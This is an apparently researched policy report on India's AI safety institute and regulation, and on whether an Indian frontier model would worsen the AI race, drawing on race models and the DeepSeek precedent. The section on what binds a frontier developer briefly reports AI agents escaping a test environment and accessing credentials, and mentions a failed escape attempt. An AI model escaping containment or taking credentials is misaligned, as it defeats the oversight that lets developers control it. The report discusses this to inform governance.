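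The accounts are consistent if the institute exists as a programme but not yet as an organisation. It has had a name, a mandate and funded projects since 2025. In October 2026 it still lacked the formal order that would make it a body with its own members. Shrivastava's description deserves the most weight because he helps run the Mission that houses the institute and had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

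None of these official publications names a director, a staff size or a budget for the institute. The Mission's original budget gives some idea of the scale. In March 2024 the cabinet set aside ₹20.46 crore (a little over $2 million) over five years for all of Safe and Trusted AI, about 0.2% of the Mission's total.

Finding more money for AI safety should not be hard. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government cut its estimate of the Mission's spending for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. The ₹1,200 crore cut was almost sixty times the five-year allocation for Safe and Trusted AI.

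### The British institute as a comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute has done more public testing of frontier models than any similar body. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its work is quite different from that of India's institute. It studies whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could escape human control. The government said at the renaming that it would not focus on bias, which is the subject of four of the Indian institute's thirteen projects.

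Access to unreleased models is the largest practical difference. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. By December 2025 the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models. No comparable test by the Indian institute is public. The closest Indian work is MeitY's small Inspect India pilot, which tested models already on the market.

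In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. At that rate it spends more in two weeks than India originally set aside for Safe and Trusted AI over five years. It has also published its evaluation software, Inspect.

The British institute can't compel a company to hand over a model either, so legal power doesn't explain the difference. Developers cooperate voluntarily, partly because its staff can tell them things they want to know about their models. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so a country can test models developed elsewhere. India could do the same, but it would first need testers whom the companies considered worth working with.

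India was also not among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At the time, India had not yet announced its own institute. Members did not need to have a frontier developer, since Kenya and Singapore were among the founders.

### Whether India has produced a safety benchmark

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same conference in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". He added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, according to Business Standard. His university is involved in two of the thirteen projects in the programme he was criticising.

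MeitY's Inspect India pilot is itself a set of safety tests, so the complaint is wrong if taken literally. IndiBias, published in 2024 by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and elsewhere, measures whether models prefer stereotyped sentences about caste, religion, gender and other traits in English and Hindi. The harmful requests that the Pilani group put to Sarvam-M could serve as another safety test.

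A narrower version of the complaint is much harder to answer, because none of these tests measures a dangerous ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The project on gender bias in farming models is meant to produce a public benchmark, but it wouldn't measure a dangerous ability either. The ministry's pilot runs on British software and is too small to rank models reliably. Foreign developers therefore have little reason to report results on tests like these when they release a model.

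### The governance guidelines

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, is the Indian government's main policy document on AI. It creates no new legal duties. The drafting committee concluded that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks, and recommended reviewing those laws for gaps. One of the document's seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", unlike the EU's.

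The committee considered severe risks, including loss of control over AI systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, and recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. The official summary acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that companies need "meaningful pressure to comply".

The action plan has three phases. In the short term, the government would set up coordinating bodies, work out how to classify risks in India and encourage voluntary frameworks. In the medium term, it would set up a national database of AI incidents and amend existing laws. It would introduce new laws for emerging risks and capabilities only in the long term. The government has carried out part of the first phase. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* reports that MeitY created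 an inter-ministerial group in April 2026 to coordinate AI policy.

MeitY had tried a much stricter approach on 1 March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and lawyers questioned whether an advisory could impose such a duty. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead of permission.

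### The delayed regulation paper

During 2026 the government moved towards legislation. In December 2025 it had told parliament that a single law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage. By July 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was calling for "a well-calibrated set of rules" and noting that even the United States had begun to restrict access to some frontier models. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) also quotes him saying the work would take some time.

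On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that he still expected industry to do most of the regulating, with technical measures alongside the law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he said on 23 October that AI's risks now warranted a law, without giving a date for the paper. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi also reported that consultations would begin within weeks.

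The original deadline for the consultation paper passed on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay, which came amid international concern about AI and encryption. The delay is understandable, because a paper published just before a major advance could be obsolete within weeks. But advances have been arriving every few months, so a government that waits for a quiet period may never publish. The paper will only begin a consultation. Parliament would then have to pass a bill, and detailed rules would have to follow, before developers had any new duties.

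### What would bind a frontier developer now

Most of the existing law that would apply to an Indian developer of a frontier model comes from the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules made under it. In April 2022, CERT-In, the national agency for responding to computer security incidents, used its powers under the Act to order companies to report many types of incident within six hours of noticing them. These include unauthorised access to computer systems and attacks on AI systems.

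| Event | Duty specific to the event under Indian law |
|---|---|
| The laboratory starts a very large training run | None |
| Its tests reveal that the model can help make a biological weapon | None |
| It publishes the model's weights | None |
| An intruder breaks in and steals the weights | Report to CERT-In within six hours |
| The model breaks into another company's computers | Probably the same report |
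| Users make deepfakes on the laboratory's own service | Label synthetic content and remove unlawful material, under the IT Rules |

The fifth row describes a realistic case. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running at OpenAI got out of their test environment and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Indian laboratory in OpenAI's position would probably have to report the incident to CERT-In, because its agents had entered someone's system without permission. It would not have to report earlier warning signs, such as a model's failed escape attempt during a test.

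General law would also apply. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers personal data in training sets, but it exempts data that people have made public themselves. Under the timetable set in November 2025, its main duties on companies take effect in May 2027. The government can order internet providers to block a service on grounds such as national security, as it did with TikTok in 2020. It could use that power against a dangerous model that a company hosts, but blocking a download page would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

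So no Indian rule would require the laboratory to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework, show the model to the safety institute or delay its release. If the laboratory offered the model in the EU, the EU's AI Act would require testing that India doesn't.

### Whether to make binding rules now

Calls for Indian rules grew after the autumn's incidents. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that experts wanted rules designed for Indian problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) adds that they favoured a mix of voluntary and binding measures, which leaves open which measures should be binding and when. Two people in the industry disagreed on this for frontier models in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

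Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, wants binding rules now. He accepts that industry bodies can agree on benchmarks and standards for red-teaming. But they can't hold their own members to account, so he wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. Lower-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards. He adds that India needs such oversight even without a frontier model of its own, because foreign models may treat people unfairly on account of their accent, caste or religion. (He works in AI testing, a business that mandatory tests would enlarge.)

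Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, argues against a blanket law for now. He says India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer", and that such a law would burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinationals that only use or adapt those models. He would make rules binding for companies that use AI in decisions about hiring, credit, insurance or public services, but keep them voluntary for the models themselves. He would change his position if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India.

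Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe disagree less than they first appear to. Padmanabhuni's examples of caste and accent bias concern how companies use models in India, and Mangalwedhe wants binding rules for that use too. The examples don't show that India needs a regulator with power over the release of frontier models. Padmanabhuni's case for that power depends on the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and for now every model that poses such a risk comes from abroad.

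Mangalwedhe's position has a timing problem. No law requires a laboratory to notify anyone before a large training run, so the government might learn that his condition had been met only when the laboratory announced the finished model. If the laboratory published the weights that day, a law passed a year later would come too late for that model. Even a year would probably be optimistic, since the institute still had no formal constitution more than twenty months after its announcement, and the consultation paper missed a 30-day deadline by more than four weeks.

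India could meet both men's main concerns by immediately passing a narrow law that applies only to models above a high compute threshold. If it used the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, even Sarvam-105B would fall far below the threshold, and start-ups that merely adapt foreign models would not come near it. The law would impose no duties on today's developers, and a laboratory planning a larger model would know its duties before it began. A compute threshold would miss a very efficient model and would need regular revision, so the law should let the government change the number or designate a model based on its abilities.

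The institute's lack of staff is a more urgent problem than the lack of a law. Without skilled testers, a regulator couldn't check the tests a law required and would have to accept whatever a developer told it. Skilled testers could start work before a law passed if developers consented, as British testers did. Mangalwedhe names independent testing, rather than another set of principles, as the immediate priority, and Padmanabhuni also wants testing capacity to grow.

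The government already has some influence over developers that doesn't depend on parliament, because it subsidises much of the computing power that Indian laboratories use. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours, three-quarters of all the hours the Mission had approved by August 2026. At the Mission's price of nearly ₹115 an hour, the run would cost around ₹80 crore, well above Sarvam's annual revenue. The Mission could hardly overlook a request of that size, and it could make approval conditional on tests for dangerous abilities before release. That condition would cover Sarvam as long as the company trained on subsidised chips, but not a rich conglomerate that bought its own.

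## Whether India would become a new party to the AI race

A *party to a race* is a competitor whose progress changes what the leaders do. A company can train its own models for years without becoming one. The Indian company Sarvam AI develops models, but there is no sign that OpenAI or Moonshot AI has changed a release date because of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek became a party in early 2025, when American rivals started responding to its releases.

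The argument that an Indian frontier model would make the race more dangerous has four premises:

1. An Indian developer gets close to the leaders.
2. The leaders respond by going faster.
3. Going faster cuts the time they spend on safety.
4. India's ties to the United States do not cancel the effect.

The conclusion holds only if all four conditions are met. If any fails, an Indian frontier model would not make the other parties race harder, though it might still be dangerous in itself.

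### A lead as time for safety

The following illustration uses invented numbers. The leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and each month it spends on safety delays its next model by a month, so it can spend up to three months on safety and still finish first. The table shows what happens when an Indian developer enters this race or a closer one, in which the nearest rival is half a month behind.

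| Indian entrant | Safety time if the nearest other rival is 3 months behind | Safety time if the nearest other rival is half a month behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | half a month |
| 12 months behind | 3 months | half a month |
| 1 month behind | 1 month | half a month |
| Level with the leader | none | none |

Only the nearest rival limits how much time the leader can spend on safety work, so an entrant twelve months behind makes no difference. An entrant one month behind reduces that time by two months in the looser race but doesn't change it in the tighter one, where an existing rival is already at least as close.

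The tighter race looks more like the present. In September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied on the Intelligence Index. Public scores leave out unreleased models, so one company may have been ahead despite the tie. But if the leaders are this close, they already have little time for safety work, and an Indian company could not reduce it by much.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

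Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

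A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* = 0, but as *e* rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To draw level, the second team must set its safety Δ lower than the leader's, so its project would succeed with probability *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to it. The two are equal when

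*s* = Δ / *e*

This is the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake, up to the maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. A newcomer 0.6 behind the leader leaves that risk unchanged, but one only 0.1 behind raises it to 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities that teams could be randomly assigned. The next table applies their formulas to a race that grows from two teams to three, with *e* = 0.5. Teams can gain a lot by dropping precautions when µ is small, while skill mostly decides who wins when µ is large.

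| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 1 | Risk of disaster, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% → 63% | 5% → 3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% → 53% | 12% → 17% |

An extra team usually raises the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

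These averages overstate what India would add today because the extra team in them is no less likely to lead than the others. Public benchmarks show that Indian developers are far behind, so the case with known capabilities is the closest match. In that case, a distant third team has no effect.

The model overstates the danger of close races. Companies that are level with each other still test their AI systems, because they have customers, employees and regulators to consider, but the model predicts that tied leaders would take no precautions. Its predictions are more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size.

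### Adding a laboratory to a crowded field

Most formal work on AI races has two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is written with the United States and China in mind, but acknowledges that the real race may also include companies and smaller states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets the number of laboratories vary. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Using a larger share this way speeds up its progress and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's stake.

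A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. When all the laboratories are alike, it equals

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. More laboratories raise the hurdle because each one takes into account a smaller share of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each has more rivals from whom it can take the prize.

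| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The risks are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it. The effect levels off, which matters for India. A third laboratory adds 22 percentage points of risk, a fourth adds six, and a fifth adds nothing, because the laboratories already spend everything on capability except the 5% that Gan's model reserves for safety. Six laboratories had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, so an Indian laboratory would arrive after the point at which newcomers speed up the others.

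In this version of the model, an additional laboratory adds no hazard of its own. Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory does. The existing laboratories may then slow down slightly when another joins, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which include up to five laboratories, because a catastrophe can start in one more place. An Indian laboratory with no published safety framework could therefore add to the danger even if no rival noticed it. This added danger would not depend on racing, and better safety practice at the laboratory would reduce it.

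### Whether the leaders would respond

Some evidence suggests that competitors cut corners under pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which unsafe choices raised their own risk of a setback. How often they made those choices depended partly on their appetite for risk, and also on their early habits, their reactions to the opponent and their fear of falling behind. Players risk much less than companies or governments do, so the experiment supports the idea that pressure leads to unsafe choices but does not measure how strong the effect would be among AI developers.

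*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would probably leave less time to work out how to control such systems and divert money and effort from safety research. The race would also make it harder for the competitors to cooperate on that research. But the paper assumes that the competitors are the United States and China, which already push each other to hurry. An Indian developer would add to that pressure only if it threatened to win something the existing rivals did not already threaten to win.

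States that are behind in the race might also cut corners on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the lagging state is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If it is both highly hostile and fairly close, it deploys a risky version to try to get ahead, and the shared danger falls once it catches up.

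India is currently too far behind to gain much from a gamble, and its relations with the United States are too friendly for the most dangerous kind of race. Its relations with China are worse, so the riskiest moment might come if an Indian developer were a few months behind a Chinese one and the Indian government saw the gap as a military threat. India could therefore create more danger while slowly approaching the frontier than after reaching it.

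### Whether India can get close

India has far fewer AI chips and much less money for AI than China or the United States. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) compares India's 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 with 110,000 H100-class chips in China and 850,000 in the United States. The Indian figure is the government's shared pool, so the comparison is rough. The paper also estimates that India could raise about $20 billion in public and private money over five years, some of it for other technologies such as quantum computing. Its figures for the second half of the decade are $147 billion for South Korea, $350 billion for China and about $1 trillion for the United States.

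Indian companies have since promised more. At the February summit, Reliance Industries and the Adani Group each outlined plans worth roughly $100 billion over ten years. In The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026), Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech points out that the four biggest American companies were talking about $800 billion in a single year. Spread evenly, the two Indian plans together come to about $20 billion a year, a fortieth of that. Much of the Indian money would presumably go into data centres that could run foreign models as well as Indian ones.

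Catching up may also get harder for India over time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. Six laboratories were close together in July 2026, which is some evidence that this had not happened by then. Followers still gain from published research and open weights, and they need less computing power each year to reach a given level. An Indian developer could plausibly stay about a year behind the leaders, but closing the last few months of the gap would take more money than any Indian developer has.

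### What a distant entrant could still change

A developer can influence others without threatening to overtake them. Sarvam would most likely do this through price, which is already its selling point. Cheap models could reduce what the leaders earn from simple tasks. In Gan's model, this might slow the race. The hurdle depends on the prize only through the product of κ and π, so halving the prize's share of the industry's value has the same effect as halving κ, which lowers the risk with three laboratories from 75% to 49%. But the prize in the model goes to whoever leads the industry, and Sarvam competes for the cheap end of the market. The leaders could respond by concentrating on expensive models that Sarvam can't match.

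Open weights might matter more if an Indian model were strong, because other developers could build on it and more of them would come close to the leaders. Gan finds that in an ideal case where every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead, so they all slow instead to the pace they would have agreed on together. One company releasing its weights is very different, since its rivals keep their own findings secret and can use what it has published.

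India also buys chips, but an order for tens of thousands of GPUs is small next to American demand. If it pushed up prices, it would slow other buyers slightly. The two conglomerates' plans could make India a much bigger customer, whether or not an Indian company trained a frontier model.

How China or Pakistan would respond is harder to judge. China is already trying to catch up with the United States, so an Indian model would need to be very good to change its plans. Pakistan has no frontier developer, but it could ask China for better military AI if India's armed forces adopted a capable Indian model. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and fought for four days in May 2025. They could rush unreliable systems into military use even if their models were far below the frontier, so a regional race could begin without India joining the global one.

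### India's place in the American bloc

India has moved closer to the United States on AI. On 20 February 2026 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Onmanorama's *India joins US-led Pax Silica amid push for stronger bilateral ties* (2026) lists the other members as Britain, Greece, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026) reports that India also signed a bilateral statement on an "India-US AI Opportunity Partnership".

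India has aligned itself with the United States but kept some freedom to act independently. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, describes the group as a way to spread American AI technology and keep out Chinese alternatives, and expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. India has reason to be wary, since its computing power still comes from Nvidia and Google processors. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that put India in a second tier of countries needing licences for advanced chips. The US government dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

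The government also worries about access to models. In June 2026, S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry (MeitY) asked for assurances that Washington would not abruptly cut India off from American frontier models, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Some people hope India can play a more independent role. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote after the February summit that a coalition of middle powers (influential states other than the United States and China) might just possibly become a third pole in the race.

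*Racing to the Precipice* gives every team the same enmity, but its formula can be adapted to let enmity vary. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.3 behind an American leader and has an enmity of 1, while an Indian developer is only 0.1 behind. The Chinese developer limits the leader's safety to 0.3. The Indian developer limits it to 0.1 divided by India's enmity, which is below 0.3 only if that enmity is more than a third. A friendly India could therefore be closer to the leader than China without reducing the leader's safety further.

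India's political alignment with the United States weakens the argument that an Indian frontier developer would intensify rivalry between states, but it does much less to weaken the argument that one would intensify competition between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and they race each other. An Indian company selling to the same customers would put the same kind of pressure on them, whatever agreements India's government had signed. China might also see an Indian frontier developer as a gain for the American side and try to go faster.

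### Agreements to slow down

An Indian frontier developer seems more likely to matter to agreements to slow AI development than to the race itself. By late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon backed the idea. The Trump administration opposed a halt, arguing that it could give China an advantage.

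Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories "at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". An Indian developer at the frontier would be another whose agreement was needed, because every capable developer outside an agreement gives those inside a reason to leave. Adding a signatory could also make the agreement less likely to last. As an illustration, if an agreement survives only while every signatory complies, and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, its chance of surviving is 81% with two signatories and 73% with three.

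Adding India as a third party would also make verification harder, because three pairs of countries would have to monitor each other instead of one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs, with verification at the centre of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that restraint between two countries lasts only while each has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead, and that this time runs out faster when their capabilities are more alike.

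A third capable party could also make laboratories less likely to slow down when a rival does. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals follow one laboratory's slight slowdown only if the prize for leading is more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it. With four laboratories, the prize must be more than eight times that value.

### India's answer to the calls for a pause

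Sources in India's IT ministry have said that calls for a pause do not apply to India. They told the Press Trust of India on 21 September 2026 that the country was not at the frontier, so "there is no reason we should pause any of our research". They said India had never necessarily meant to build frontier models, and wanted applications and models that worked for its people. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) reports that they also said the government was concerned about safety and was tightening the rules on reporting incidents. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026), published a week later, similarly argues that slowing down could delay abilities India is still building.

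The ministry's reasoning is sound for a short pause. A developer twelve months behind that kept going at the leaders' old speed would still be six months behind after a six-month pause, but would be six months ahead after an eighteen-month one. Indian developers may not have the resources to keep up that speed, but a long pause would give them time and give investors a reason to help. In Gan's model, a common rule stretches an 18-month transition to 69 months. An agreement that lasted that long could not leave out everyone who was a year or two behind when it began.

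The ministry's position also doesn't cover what India would do if it reached the frontier. The ministry's reason for not pausing is that India is behind. That reason would no longer apply if Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, or a later one, caught up, but India might still not agree to pause.

### Participant or holdout

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to expect more restraint from India if it caught up. In its model of two firms, the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety level that rises steadily. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can only settle into a pattern of restraint, and in between either outcome is possible. Under restraint, the firm that is behind still races until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait. Once they are level and not too far above the safe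 level, both pause.

India's present policy matches what this model predicts for a follower, even one that would cooperate later. Catching up would give India a reason to stop, because its own progress would then add to a danger it shared. But the model is a game between two firms, and a state with several rivals might behave differently. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest models. India does not require laboratories to disclose large training runs, so other countries would have trouble knowing whether it had stopped.

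India's nuclear history gives some idea of the terms it might accept in an AI agreement. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it sees as discriminating between the states that already had nuclear weapons and everyone else, but it has observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998. It would probably raise the same objection to an AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep their lead. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) wants India to support a temporary, verifiable pause, but insists that the pause must not be used to preserve that lead.

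India might be easier to persuade to join an agreement before it reaches the frontier. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries. India has already asked Washington for reliable access to American models. Guaranteeing that access in exchange for limits on the largest Indian training runs would give both sides something they want, but the guarantee would be worth less to India once an Indian company had a comparable model.

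If India did hold out, it would be in a weak position as long as it trained on imported chips. The United States could restrict sales, as the Biden administration's rule would have done, and monitors could start with the records of chips shipped to a few large data centres. Chips already in India would keep working, so restricting sales would affect its next model more than its current one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says there is value in letting other countries that might develop powerful AI commit to restraint, but warns that checking claims about AI systems still raises unsolved technical problems. India could start before these are solved by promising to declare its largest training runs in advance, on condition that the United States and China did the same.

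## What earlier entrants did to competition and rules

China, France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have all produced notable AI developers since the first American ones. Their records can be used to test the race models, in which an entrant changes the leaders' behaviour only if it gets close to them. Release dates help separate the effect of an AI model from the effect of the country behind it, because a release cannot have caused anything that happened before it.

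### DeepSeek and its rivals

On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem in writing before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had been available as a preview for four months and in full for less than seven weeks. DeepSeek published the weights and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Sherwood News puts the training cost at about $6 million, on a small cluster of older Nvidia chips. That figure excludes research, failed experiments and the price of the chips.

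A week after the release, Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in a day, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. On 31 January it released o3-mini, which gave ChatGPT's free users a reasoning model for the first time. This is the clearest case of a foreign entrant changing what a leading American company did, though the change may have been small, since OpenAI had already promised o3-mini for the end of January. Altman also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, one of its first two open-weight language models since 2019.

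The investors were wrong about chips. R1 did not slow down the big American companies, which raised their spending on data centres during 2025. In Gan's model, a cheap rival could slow the race by reducing the prize for winning it, but R1 hardly reduced that prize. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed in mid-2026 with the Chinese models GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that account for Anthropic's revenue.

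DeepSeek has kept cutting prices. Dolphin Research (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that an October update to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model reduced the cost of an agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan (less than 20 US cents). Dolphin Research expects the update to hurt other companies' light models most, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Sarvam AI now competes in this class, so an Indian company selling cheap models would put pressure on the leaders in the same part of the market where DeepSeek already does.

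### American policy after DeepSeek

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek released R1, but the release started an argument about whether the restrictions worked. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described R1 as a sign of how quickly China could innovate around them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew the opposite lesson and called for stricter controls.

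The US government then alternated between tightening and loosening its restrictions. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the American curbs devastated Nvidia's market share in China and boosted investment in Chinese chipmakers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a panel of US agencies had approved putting the firms on a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The state of trade relations explains these reversals better than the quality of Chinese models does, because restrictions driven by quality should have tightened as the models improved.

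In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies (Chen, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The reason was a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). That concern is about who runs the service and which government can demand its data, so it would apply to a mediocre Chinese model too.

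### What happened to safety rules

DeepSeek made its main safety promise before it released R1, so R1 can't have caused it. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic text much like the one that developers had signed around the Seoul summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Despite that promise, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek a failing grade, along with xAI and Mistral. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments, although that round seems to have been a plan for future work, with nothing yet to sign.

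The Chinese government's position shifted more. A later Carnegie Endowment study (2025) finds that after R1, China gave more priority to AI as a source of growth but also discussed catastrophic risks more concretely. In February 2025, it launched a body that it describes as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, though planning must have started before R1's release less than a month earlier. By September 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China was covering a third version of China's safety governance framework, official warnings about loss of control, and talks with the United States on AI.

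American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both events came before DeepSeek released R1. China took part in such talks because of its size and its military, though better models probably gave both governments more reason to talk.

A change by an American company may matter more for India. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not name DeepSeek and may have had other rivals in mind. But under a clause like this, a newcomer could lead a top developer to relax its precautions by releasing a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, even if the newcomer had not overtaken that developer.

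### How close the followers are

Testers can express the gap between developers in months. They take a follower's model, find an earlier model from the leaders that does equally well, and count the time between the two releases. Britain's AI Security Institute applied this method to cyberattack skills in July 2026, comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

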